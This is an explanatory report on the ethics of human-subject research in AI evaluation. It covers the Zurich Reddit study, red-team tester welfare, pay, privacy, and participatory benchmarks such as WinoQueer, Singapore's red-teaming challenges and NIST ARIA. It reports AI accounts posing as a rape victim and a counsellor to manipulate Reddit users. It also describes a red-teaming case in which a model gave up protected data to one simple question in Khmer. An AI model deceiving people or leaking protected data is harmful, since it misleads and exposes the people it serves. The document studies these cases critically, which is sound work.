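Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's minds on Reddit. They used r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view, so the researchers could measure success by counting deltas. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-generated comments in about four months. The forum's members didn't know they were part of an experiment, and neither its moderators nor Reddit had agreed to it.

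Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that a second language model read Reddit users' earlier posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, so that the replies could play on these traits. The accounts also had invented identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, but they evidently didn't count false testimony about rape as harmful.

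A faculty ethics committee had seen the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and complying fully with the platform's rules. But the advice wasn't binding, and the researchers ran the study in secret on a forum that banned bots and undisclosed AI comments. The moderators also accused them of switching from the approved arguments, which were based on general values, to personalised ones that the committee hadn't approved (Notebookcheck).

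The university said the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. But according to the moderators, the committee told them that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. If a researcher can take an approved plan to another employer and carry it out differently, someone has to be responsible for checking on it, and no one clearly had that responsibility in this case.

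The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They added that malicious people could already use the same technology on a large scale. These are good reasons to study AI persuasion, but they don't explain why a model had to pose as a rape victim. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

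The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university at first declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish. The committee plans to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before they begin. The main result, that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters, comes from the draft the researchers abandoned, so it is weak evidence about AI persuasion.

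### When may researchers hide the truth?

The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), would allow research without consent under four conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, the knowledge must be worth the intrusion, and the researchers must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. In an organised community, she would require permission from whoever looks after it, as a researcher would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

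By these standards the Reddit experiment should not have gone ahead as it did. Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist alone would probably have taken it out of the low-risk category, although she admits she might not have foreseen this as a committee member. Researchers could also have learned much by other methods. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or a language model. Some opponents received personal details that the participants had supplied. The participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers could still measure whether personalised arguments worked better.

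Results from that design may not carry over to Reddit, because people who debate an assigned topic for pay may care less about it than someone who has posted a sincere opinion there. This is a reason to ask the moderators to help with a more realistic study, and they say they gladly assist researchers who approach them first.

Hiding a study's purpose is usually easier to justify than hiding the study itself. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues tested a chatbot that inserted personalised advertisements into its answers. They didn't tell their 179 participants beforehand that the study was about advertising, because people looking for advertisements can't show whether ordinary users would notice them. Li, Min and colleagues (2026) used a milder cover story in *TUX*. They asked participants to guess where a "like-minded peer" had placed things such as a beach on a scale from calm to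 crowded. Mentioning a peer was meant to encourage careful thought. Participants who learn the truth about that peer probably won't mind, but someone who confided in a supposed rape victim may feel humiliated to learn that the victim was invented.

Researchers who deceive participants should debrief them, which means telling them what was false and why, and correcting any false information. McKee recommends doing this as soon as data collection is complete. In a study that runs for months, it would be better to debrief each person at the end of their session, unless they are likely to tell future participants about the deception. Suppose the health service tells test users that a nurse wrote advice that came from its chatbot. In the debriefing, the service should tell users which advice came from the chatbot, have a nurse correct any mistakes, and give users a simple way to remove their data.

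Debriefing works poorly on a public forum. Researchers can write to users who received AI comments, but they can't trace everyone who read the false stories, and a correction may not undo the impression a moving story made. Members may also wonder for years whether they are arguing with a person. No individual participant can consent to this damage to the forum on behalf of the others, which is a strong reason to ask the moderators' permission.

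### Distress among testers and reviewers

Red-team testers risk a different kind of harm because they have to help create the disturbing material. To find out whether a chatbot will assist an abuser, a tester has to write as an abuser would, often for hours. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, treat this as a workplace safety problem and look for remedies in other jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. An actor, for instance, may have a routine for stepping out of a violent role after a performance. These jobs are a sensible source of ideas, but the comparison doesn't show which ideas work for red-team testers.

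Researchers have studied content moderators, who review disturbing posts for a living, for longer than they have studied participants in AI evaluations. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), an experiment in a working review operation, found that showing material in greyscale reduced its emotional impact, while fully blurring it made the work difficult. Greyscale costs almost nothing, so evaluators should offer it to people who look at violent images, though it doesn't help those who only read text.

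People in distress are often sent to a counsellor for a single session in which they relive what upset them. This is called psychological debriefing, and it is different from the debriefing that reveals a deception to research participants. A Cochrane review of trials with people who had been through traumatic events, such as accidents, found no evidence that it prevented post-traumatic stress disorder, and one trial suggested that it could do harm. These findings may not apply fully to testers, whose experiences differ, but a company still shouldn't make such sessions compulsory. It can offer testers voluntary, confidential counselling with a counsellor who doesn't report to their manager.

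The surest way to protect people is to reduce the amount of disturbing material they see. Suppose the health service has 10,000 conversations about self-harm and wants to know how often its chatbot failed. If raters read a random 1,000, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points. Reading all 10,000 would cut this to about one point if the conversations represent a much larger number of future ones, but at 50 conversations a day it would take 200 working days instead of 20. If the team doesn't need that precision, it has no good reason to make anyone read the other 9,000.

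Testers should also know beforehand what they may see, and be able to refuse a topic without explaining why or losing pay. A tester who has lost a brother to suicide shouldn't have to tell her supervisor to avoid working on suicide prompts.

### Hazardous tasks

Some uplift studies give participants tasks that could injure them or teach them something dangerous. The usual protections for test users don't cover the second risk, because a participant may later use what they learned to harm a stranger.

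Researchers can screen applicants by checking their identity and references and asking why they want to take part. But malicious applicants are rare and can lie, so a study shouldn't depend on catching them. It is safer to choose a task that would do little damage even if a participant were malicious. In biology, participants can practise a general technique on harmless material. In a cyberattack exercise, they can attack an isolated copy of a network. Results from a harmless substitute are less direct evidence about a real attack, and researchers should say so in their report.

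Researchers can also limit what any one person learns by giving different parts of a sequence to different people, not explaining how the parts fit together, and keeping the models' answers on computers that stay in the laboratory. But if nobody attempts the whole sequence, the study can't show how often a single person would complete it. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous the sequence is.

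A qualified supervisor has to be present and able to stop the work. This can conflict with the study's design, since hints from the supervisor would help participants succeed. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, participants worked without guidance from staff. In such a trial, the supervisor can intervene only for safety, and the researchers can record each intervention and count the attempt as unfinished.

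Researchers should tell participants that they are standing in for malicious users, because some will object. They should also protect participants' names with particular care. A student could have trouble with a future employer, or at a border, if others learned that she had done unusually well in a study of weapons-related skills. Researchers should leave detailed instructions and transcripts out of the published report.

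### Pay and dependence

In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Shmueli and colleagues argued that language technology researchers discussed the ethics of crowdwork mostly as a matter of pay and neglected the risks of the tasks themselves. But pay is still far from settled. McKee cites a study in which the median participant on a popular online platform earned $2 an hour, and suggests using a living wage as the standard instead of the legal minimum.

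Pay rates reported in 2026 vary widely. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*, paid people about £7 an hour to watch and compare AI-generated lessons for about 70 minutes. Li and colleagues paid an average of $10.04 an hour. Participants in the UK government's study of whether AI systems admit to being AI received at least £12 an hour. Since April 2026, the minimum wage for UK employees aged 21 and over has been £12.71 an hour, but it generally doesn't cover crowdworkers, because they count as self-employed.

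Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. The median session in the study by Li and colleagues lasted about 12 minutes, which comes to $2 at $10.04 an hour. A participant who spent another six minutes finding and reading about the study would have earned about $6.70 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Researchers can't see how long people search, but they can time the instructions in a pilot. McKee also recommends a bonus when a session takes longer than planned.

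High pay can cause problems too, because a person who needs rent money may accept a risk she would otherwise refuse, or hide a history of depression to get into a study that excludes people with one. Ethicists call this undue influence. The danger may be smaller than they often assume. Halpern and colleagues (2021) offered patients different sums, up to $500, to join real clinical trials, and found no evidence that higher sums made people disregard the risks. Low pay isn't a remedy in any case, because poor people will still take part and earn less for the same risk.

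The timing of pay may matter as much as the amount. Suppose a study pays £10 for each of eight sessions and a £200 bonus at the end. A participant who becomes distressed in the seventh session would lose £210 by leaving after it. If the researchers spread the bonus evenly, each session would pay £35, and she would lose only that amount. More people would probably drop out, which is bad for the results, but a participant who stays only because of the bonus isn't really free to withdraw.

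Employees depend on a company even more than paid volunteers do. An employee whose manager invites her to test a new model may fear for her career if she declines, so someone outside her reporting line should invite her, and her manager shouldn't learn her answer. McKee also warns about the confidentiality agreements that AI companies may require. Even if an agreement allows people to report harm, its legal language can make them afraid to. A company can state in one plain sentence at the top of the agreement that participants may always talk to a doctor, a lawyer, a regulator or the ethics board.

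### Conversations that identify people

Participants can type anything into a chatbot, so transcripts, unlike questionnaires, can contain personal details that researchers never asked for. People mention their employer, their children's school or the illness of a neighbour who never agreed to take part. The Reddit researchers had a model guess five personal traits from ordinary posts, and anyone who obtains a study's transcripts could try the same.

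Participants should therefore know before they start that the team will keep their exact words, and that they shouldn't enter real names. Software can remove many names and addresses afterwards, but it often misses details that identify someone only in combination. Before releasing transcripts, researchers could ask a model to guess each author's age, occupation and home town, and compare its guesses with what the participants reported. If the guesses are often correct, the team should publish the ratings and keep the conversations private. Lin and colleagues removed identifiers from the judgements they released, and they store identity information separately in encrypted form.

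Anonymity makes it harder for participants to withdraw their data, because researchers can't delete a conversation if they don't know whose it is. Researchers can get around this by showing each participant a random code at the end of the session, which she can send them later to have her conversation deleted without giving her name. McKee recommends that consent forms state when researchers will no longer be able to find and remove someone's data.

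Once a company has trained a model on a conversation, deleting the file doesn't remove the conversation's influence on the model. Retraining the model without the conversation does, but this can cost millions for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data among several smaller models and combining their answers, so that the company only has to retrain the one trained on the deleted data. Developers of large language models normally train one model on all the data, so this rarely helps them. Other methods adjust the finished model to suppress what it learned from the conversation, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

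It is better to keep evaluation conversations out of training, which also prevents the model from learning the test. If a company wants to train on them, it should ask for separate consent, wait perhaps 60 days before training, and tell participants that they can't fully withdraw after that. If a consent form promises withdrawal "at any time" without mentioning training, the company probably can't keep that promise.

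### Do researchers report how they protected people?

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, used a language model to analyse every paper from five annual meetings of two large AI conferences, held between 2021 and 2023. About 9 per cent of the papers presented new data collected from people. The table shows how many of those papers mentioned each of three basic protections.

| Protection mentioned | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both, weighted |
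|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Pay | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

McKee calls the analysis exploratory, and the model may have misread some papers. Some studies may also have obtained consent without the paper mentioning it. Still, the gap between the conferences is too large for a few errors to explain. Part of the gap is probably due to a checklist NeurIPS introduced in 2021, which asks authors about ethics approval and pay. Reporting is no better in studies of social media. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found a term such as "institutional review board" in only 13.9 per cent of the Reddit-based papers it examined.

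McKee recommends that before a study begins, researchers obtain independent review, ask colleagues for criticism and avoid deception where they can. During the study, they should obtain consent, limit risk, pay fairly, answer participants' messages quickly and give participants a chance to comment. Afterwards, they should report the ethics review, consent, source of participants, sampling method, duration, pay and procedure. These steps are not demanding by the standards of psychology, and a reader could check the whole list in a few minutes if conferences made authors fill it in.

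*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice to set out what evaluators should document, including human subjects and ethics at the design stage. Its platform fills in a card for each benchmark automatically from published sources. This saves evaluators from completing another form, but a card can't include an ethics review that nobody reported. The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation the platform looks for. Automatic cards can expose such gaps, but someone still has to require authors to fill them.

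### Working without an ethics board

Some researchers don't have access to an ethics board. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) states that its study had no formal ethics review for this reason. The analysis covered 113 people who supervised a simulated AI assistant through an invented day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant couldn't access anyone's real accounts, and the study collected no names or contact details. Participants gave informed consent and could leave by closing the page. They received $10 for about 11 minutes, or roughly $55 an hour.

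These were sensible precautions for a study that was likely, at worst, to bore its participants. But a researcher who decides alone that a study is harmless may miss risks an outsider would see, as the people who checked the Reddit comments apparently did. Independent researchers can pay a commercial board or find a university partner whose board will review the work. If they can't do either, they can send the plan and consent form to two people with no stake in the results, at least one of whom resembles the participants, and publish the criticism with the paper. These advisers can't forbid a study as a board can, so a researcher without a board should not run any study that involves deception about personal matters, people in crisis or hazardous skills.

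## How do affected communities help to design and run tests?

Evaluators asked most of the participants described so far to try a chatbot, rate its answers or attack it. Members of an affected community can also help decide what a test covers. They can take part at five stages: choosing what to measure, writing the test items, trying the system, judging its answers and interpreting the results.

Suppose the health service invites people who depend on its telephone advice line to help design the tests. They might say that wrong advice worries them less than having nobody to ring at night when they are too ill to type. The evaluators would then measure how many callers can finish a conversation with the chatbot. Callers who join only to judge answers can't add a missing question like this one. The callers could also describe symptoms in their own words for the test cases, try a prototype at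 home, say which replies they would have ignored, and explain why so many people gave up at the third question.

### A benchmark built from a survey

*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is a well-documented, community-built benchmark designed to measure language models' bias against LGBTQ+ people. Felkner and colleagues asked LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them, whereas earlier researchers had usually collected stereotypes from crowdworkers or volunteers among the general public. The newest models they tested date from 2022, so the benchmark is now mostly of historical interest.

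They recruited through university mailing lists, the online channels of LGBTQ+ groups, and social media. The 295 people who took part were all English-speaking adults. The consent form warned them that the questions could be upsetting, and they could skip any question or stop. The researchers then turned the answers into test items:

1. They read every answer, sorted the stereotypes by identity group, and extracted 182 phrases, such as "are sinful".
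2. They put the phrases into 11 sentence patterns, using 60 names, three sets of pronouns and words for nine groups, such as bisexual or transgender people.
3. They paired each sentence with a copy about people outside the group. "LGBTQ people are sinful", for example, became "Heterosexual people are sinful".
4. For each of the resulting 45,540 pairs, they calculated which sentence a model found more probable, counting only the words that both sentences share.

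A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ+ people, so an unbiased model would score 50. The 20 models averaged 66.5, with scores from 55.8 to 79.8. The score does not reflect the strength of the preference, so a pair counts the same whether the model assigns one sentence twice the probability of the other or only 1 per cent more.

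The overall score could also hide large differences between groups. The medium-sized version of GPT-2 had the lowest overall score, 55.8, but scored 97.3 on stereotypes about asexual people. Its score for transgender people was 27.2, which means it usually attached those stereotypes to people who aren't transgender.

The researchers also tested whether text written by a community reduces bias more than news articles about it, a hypothesis from *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an earlier version of the project. They trained 16 of the models further on about four million sentences from either news or tweets. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with news and to 49.5 with tweets.

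Half of the models trained on tweets ended up below 50 and now leaned the other way, so the average of 49.5 came partly from opposite biases cancelling out. These models were on average 7.5 points away from 50, compared with 9.2 for models trained on news and 16.5 before the extra training. Tweets still did better than news, but the difference was much smaller than the one between the average scores. The researchers also selected the tweets mainly by hashtag, so they couldn't be sure that LGBTQ+ people had written them.

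The survey left out anyone under 18 and anyone who didn't speak English. Older people, Black, Hispanic and Native American people, and people from poorer countries were underrepresented. Felkner and colleagues admit these gaps and add that a low score doesn't prove a model is free of the stereotypes.

Later researchers filled some of these gaps. Gamboa and Lee adapted the benchmark to Filipino. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, repeated the survey method with Jewish participants and had GPT-3.5 turn the answers into test items. GPT-3.5 did this so badly that they concluded using it would cancel many of the benefits of asking the community.

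The survey is more useful today than the scoring, which needs word probabilities that companies rarely disclose. The scoring could also miss some harms, since a chatbot that would never call anyone sinful might still give a gay teenager worse advice. Evaluators could keep the survey but use the harms people report to write realistic test conversations.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a test for cultural bias with Humane Intelligence, a US non-profit. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the agency worked with partner institutes in nine Asian countries to find 54 experts, mostly in language and culture rather than AI. In two online workshops, the experts gave examples of prejudice in their countries and voted on which kinds mattered most.

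Their votes revealed gaps in a standard test. IMDA had based the discussion on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used test of prejudices found in the United States. It has no category for region, but experts from five of the nine countries put regional prejudice among their top three concerns. The Indian experts added caste. The Vietnamese experts explained that age prejudice in their country tends to favour older people.

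The experts then spent half a day testing four models without knowing which was which. They had to write as ordinary users would, and earned more points if they needed fewer messages. They flagged 2,209 responses, of which annotators accepted 1,335 as biased. In 86 per cent of the accepted cases, a single message had produced the biased response. Another 308 people took part online that December. They flagged 3,104 responses, of which annotators accepted 1,887.

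One tester asked a model to write a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. An evaluator who didn't know Singapore's ethnic stereotypes would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

Annotators accepted 67 per cent of the flagged responses in regional languages, compared with 49 per cent in English. IMDA sees this as a sign that models' safeguards work less well outside English. That is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it because they are shares of the responses that testers chose to flag, not of all responses. In addition, IMDA's staff judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged those in that country's language. If the local annotators judged responses more strictly, they would have produced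 the same gap. Bilingual annotators who judged both sets could have settled whether strictness explained it.

A second challenge provides evidence that depends less on annotators' opinions. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but got data from the same application immediately with one simple question in Khmer. This is a single example, and IMDA has not yet published the full results. But in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA staff point out that many safety evaluations still rely on English benchmarks, even though people increasingly use these systems in other languages.

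After the first challenge, IMDA planned to build benchmarks from the data, and IndiaAI, the hub for India's national AI programme, was considering a similar exercise with more Indian languages. IMDA's report on the challenge recommends improvements to developers but does not mention any change that a developer made to a model.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

In the pilot of NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), almost anyone could join the red teaming, but testers had little say in what NIST measured. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals and planning trips. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

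NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, red teaming, and field testing, in which people used them as they normally would. Any adult living in the United States could enrol in the red teaming, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). The field testing had 19 testers, according to *Branching Out* (2025).

NIST (2025) published example scores for one application per task. The scores measure the risk that an application gives invalid or unreliable answers, on a scale where 10 is the worst. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task.

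| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Tests with people showed more risk than the fixed prompts did for two applications, but less for the meal planner. The meal planner's fixed list had only eight prompts. One was a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and few field testers are likely to have asked for that. NIST wrote the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show what the developers' own tests missed.

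Field testers and annotators also judged the same conversations differently. The trip planner's risk score was 1.67 based on field testers' answers and 3.06 based on annotators' labels. Perhaps the testers were asking about places they didn't know and couldn't tell when a bus route was wrong. For the television guide, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58.

The way NIST combines answers affects how much one person's experience counts. In an example on NIST's slides, the users' score for each question is the median answer. Suppose a meal planner gives a recipe with nuts to a field tester who has a nut allergy, while the other 18 testers report no problem. The median would show no problem. Evaluators should report the worst answers alongside the typical one, and ask the people at risk which harms a summary score must not hide.

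The 30 highest-scoring red teamers then tested office software at a conference. They also assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for red teaming, which gave them some influence over the method. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for the organiser, Humane Intelligence, argue that such events draw on the diversity of a whole country. But participants chose whether to enrol, and the final 30 were chosen for their skill at breaking systems.

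### Test questions from Africa and judgements from India

*Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that Google ran with local researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. Using a phone app, 155 experts, including doctors, bankers and civil rights advocates, wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages to provoke bad answers from AI models. They may know of health rumours or frauds that a developer in California has never heard of. The questions improve a model only if someone tests it with them and corrects the faults they reveal.

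For *Pariksha* (2024), Watts and colleagues had people in India make 90,000 judgements of answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, and had a language model judge answers as well. People and the model agreed fairly well on which of two answers was better, but less well when scoring single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. IMDA wants to automate more of its testing because human testers and annotators are expensive. These results suggest that it should check a model's judgements in each language before relying on them.

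### Audits by the people affected

In a participatory audit, people examine a system that already affects them, often without help from the company that runs it. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's tool for cropping photo previews seemed to favor white faces. They tested this by posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and checking which one the preview showed.

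Twitter tested its photo-cropping tool for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none. When its researchers tested the tool again, they found that it departed from equal treatment by 4 per cent in favour of white people and 8 per cent in favour of women. In 2021 the company stopped cropping standard-sized photos in its phone app. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) discusses the case and argues that ordinary users can find harms that professional auditors overlook.

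The Twitter audit was easy because anyone could post a photo and see the result. But an applicant rejected by a hiring program can't see how it scored other applicants. To audit the program, applicants would have to pool their results, or get a trade union or regulator to obtain the company's records.

### Criticisms of participation

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to look responsible. One way to check for this is to see who did the work at each stage.

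| Stage | WinoQueer | Singapore, 2024 | ARIA pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Researchers chose the topic, and LGBTQ+ people named the harms | Invited experts voted, and the organisers made the final selection | NIST |
| Writing test items | Researchers, from the survey answers | Experts and online participants | NIST for the fixed prompts, testers for the rest |
| Trying the system | Researchers, automatically | Experts and online participants | Red teamers and field testers |
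| Judging answers | Researchers, by formula | Local annotators and IMDA staff | Annotators and testers |
| Interpreting results | Researchers, who call themselves queer people and allies | The organisers, with feedback from participants | NIST |

None of the three projects gave participants control over the conclusions, but that doesn't make the projects dishonest. NIST, for example, told its red teamers only that the results "may inform guidelines", which was a suitably modest promise. With little extra effort, organisers could also say at the start which decisions are still open, show participants a draft of the conclusions, and publish any objections.

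Sloane and colleagues also point out that participation is work, even when organisers treat it as a favour or a game. Organisers should therefore pay participants, as well as the organisations that recruit them or explain local concerns. Paying 457 red teamers $20 an hour for three hours each would cost about $27,000. According to TIME (2023), the Indian non-profit Karya pays people who produce language data at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the local minimum wage, and gives them a share of the income when it resells the data.

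A harder problem is that organisers may treat a few people as representative of a whole group. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants in the Singapore challenge came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the country's AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association. If a prejudice affects one person in 20, a random group of six has only about a 26 per cent chance of including anyone it affects. No country's experts put sexual orientation or disability among their top three concerns, though gay or disabled people might have voted differently. As a result, neither topic got its own category in the test, although testers could raise both under an open category.

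Organisers can reduce this problem by reserving places for smaller groups and running an anonymous survey alongside the workshops. They should also describe the results as the views of six specialists from Japan, not as the view of Japan.

A general-purpose model that writes essays, gives medical advice and screens job applicants affects too many people for any single community to represent them all. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem and proposes a layer between the general model and its individual applications, in which people from one field, such as health care or journalism, develop shared rules and tools. For example, patient groups and nurses from several health services could maintain common tests for symptom chatbots. Callers who depend on one service's telephone line could then test the chatbot meant to replace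 it.

This makes participation manageable, but it doesn't give these groups control over the underlying model. For example, they can advise a health service to reject a chatbot that misunderstands a dialect, but they still need the model's developer to correct the fault if it lies in the underlying model.

### Collective consent and the CARE principles

A test can use something that belongs to a group, such as its language or traditional medical knowledge. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 speakers of an Indigenous language let a company record them for a test. The company uses the recordings to show that its product works in that language, and then sells machine translations of ceremonial texts. The 200 could consent only for themselves. The product also affects the other 4,800 speakers, who never agreed to this and some of whom refused to be recorded.

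For such cases, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. Their name stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics:

- Collective benefit means that the people as a whole should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control means that Indigenous peoples decide how others may use data about them, their lands and their knowledge.
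- Responsibility means that those who use the data must show how they support the people's self-determination, for example by training members to run tests themselves.
- Ethics means that the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses of the data.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) warns that powerful organisations can take over participatory projects for their own ends. It also describes a project led by the broadcaster Te Hiku Media, in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated about 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. The community then had to prevent companies from obtaining the recordings. Te Hiku Media has since developed a licence that allows others to use such data only in ways that benefit Māori.

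Community control of test data conflicts with the scientific practice of publishing data so that others can check results. But it can improve a test. If a community organisation keeps the test items, runs them on a developer's model and returns only the scores, the developer can't train the model on the items. An independent auditor could check the items' quality under a confidentiality agreement.

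Evaluators who seek collective consent need to know who can give it. Some Indigenous peoples have a council with recognised authority, though its members may overlook women or young people. LGBTQ+ people and callers to an advice line have no such body. Evaluators can consult several of their organisations and survey a wider sample, but they shouldn't call the result collective consent. Even a council that can approve a study can't consent for a member who doesn't want to be recorded.

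## How does consultation change an assessment of risk?

Members of an affected community can help write a test and still have no effect on whether an organisation uses the AI system being tested. Consultation affects that decision only if someone identifies a specific risk from what people say, measures it, and compares the result with a limit the organisation has agreed to respect.

### An invented case: a chatbot for benefit claims

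Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country wants a chatbot to help people claim disability benefit. The chatbot asks claimants about their condition, tells them whether they seem to qualify, and helps them fill in the form. The agency expects 100,000 eligible people a year to use it. This case and its figures are invented.

The agency starts by listing everyone the chatbot could affect, which is called stakeholder mapping. The list includes claimants, carers who claim for someone else, charities that help with appeals, the agency's telephone advisers, and taxpayers. For each group, the agency notes how badly the chatbot could harm them and how much influence they have. The telephone advisers have a trade union, but people who wrongly give up on a claim have no one to represent them, so the agency talks to those people first. It has to find them through charities because its records contain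 only people who claimed.

The agency pays 24 people for interviews. The interviewers ask about the last time a claim went wrong, what the person lost and what they did about it, because asking what they think of AI would mostly produce general opinions. A woman with multiple sclerosis says she can walk to the shop on a good day but may then spend two days in bed. On a form, she ticked "yes" to a question about whether she could walk 50 metres, concluded that she didn't qualify, and put off claiming for seven months. Because she hadn't made a claim, there was no decision she could appeal against.

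The team turns her story into a risk scenario, a chain of events from cause to harm. In it, someone with a fluctuating condition describes a good day, and the chatbot doesn't ask about bad ones. It tells her she probably doesn't qualify, and she loses €400 a month that the agency won't backdate. A general statement such as "The chatbot may be unfair to disabled people" would be too vague to test.

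The team judges severity using three criteria from the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first is scale, or how serious the harm is. For some interviewees, €400 is most of the rent. The second is scope, which covers how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are and how long the harm lasts. About 15 per cent of eligible people have fluctuating conditions. The third is reversibility, or whether anyone can undo the harm, and these people can't recover the lost payments. The agency had rated wrong advice as a moderate risk because it assumed people could appeal, and now rates it as high. It still has to find out how likely the harm is.

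The agency had planned to launch the chatbot if no more than 5 per cent of eligible users gave up on claiming after using it. A panel of claimants objects that the overall rate could meet this limit even if the rate were much higher among people like the woman with multiple sclerosis. The agency therefore adds a second limit of 6 per cent for any group that makes up at least a tenth of users. It chooses 6 per cent because its telephone advisers wrongly put off about that share of callers with fluctuating conditions. It sets both limits before testing so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

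For the test, the agency recruits 600 people with stable conditions and 400 with fluctuating ones. It has already found all of them eligible, so it knows the right answer. They describe their condition to the chatbot in their own words and then say whether they would claim.

| Eligible users | Share of users | Gave up, first version | Gave up, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable condition | 85% | 12 of 600 (2%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
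| Fluctuating condition | 15% | 72 of 400 (18%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| **All, weighted by share of users** | 100% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The first version meets the original limit of 5 per cent, so without the consultation the agency would have launched it. But it fails the limit for groups, because the whole margin of error around 18 per cent, from about 14 to 22 per cent, is above that limit. The agency postpones the launch. Its engineers read the 72 conversations and find that in 61 of them the chatbot never asked whether the condition varied. They add questions about bad days and an offer of a call from an adviser. In a new test with different people, 3 per cent of those with fluctuating conditions give up, and the upper end of the margin of error, about 5 per cent, is still within the limit. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because everyone in the test had once managed to claim and was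 probably more persistent than people who never did.

The first version would have led about 4,400 eligible people a year to give up. If each lost €400 a month for six months, claimants would lose about €10.6 million, which the agency's accounts would show as a saving. This is a good reason not to let an organisation decide alone how much harm is acceptable, and not to make consultation depend on the organisation's own risk tolerance, as NIST's MEASURE 1.3 does.

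Finally, the agency reports back to the interviewees and publishes a record that links the interview to the scenario, the test, the 18 per cent and the postponed launch. The record includes the original plan so that readers can see what the consultation changed. Claimants had also asked for an all-night telephone line. The agency turns this down because of the cost and says so in the record.

### What affected people know, and what they can't know alone

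Unlike the agency, the woman with multiple sclerosis knew how a reasonable question leads to a wrong answer, what losing the money does to a household, and that the right of appeal was useless to her. Experts could have worked out some of this, but the agency's experts had assumed appeals would correct mistakes.

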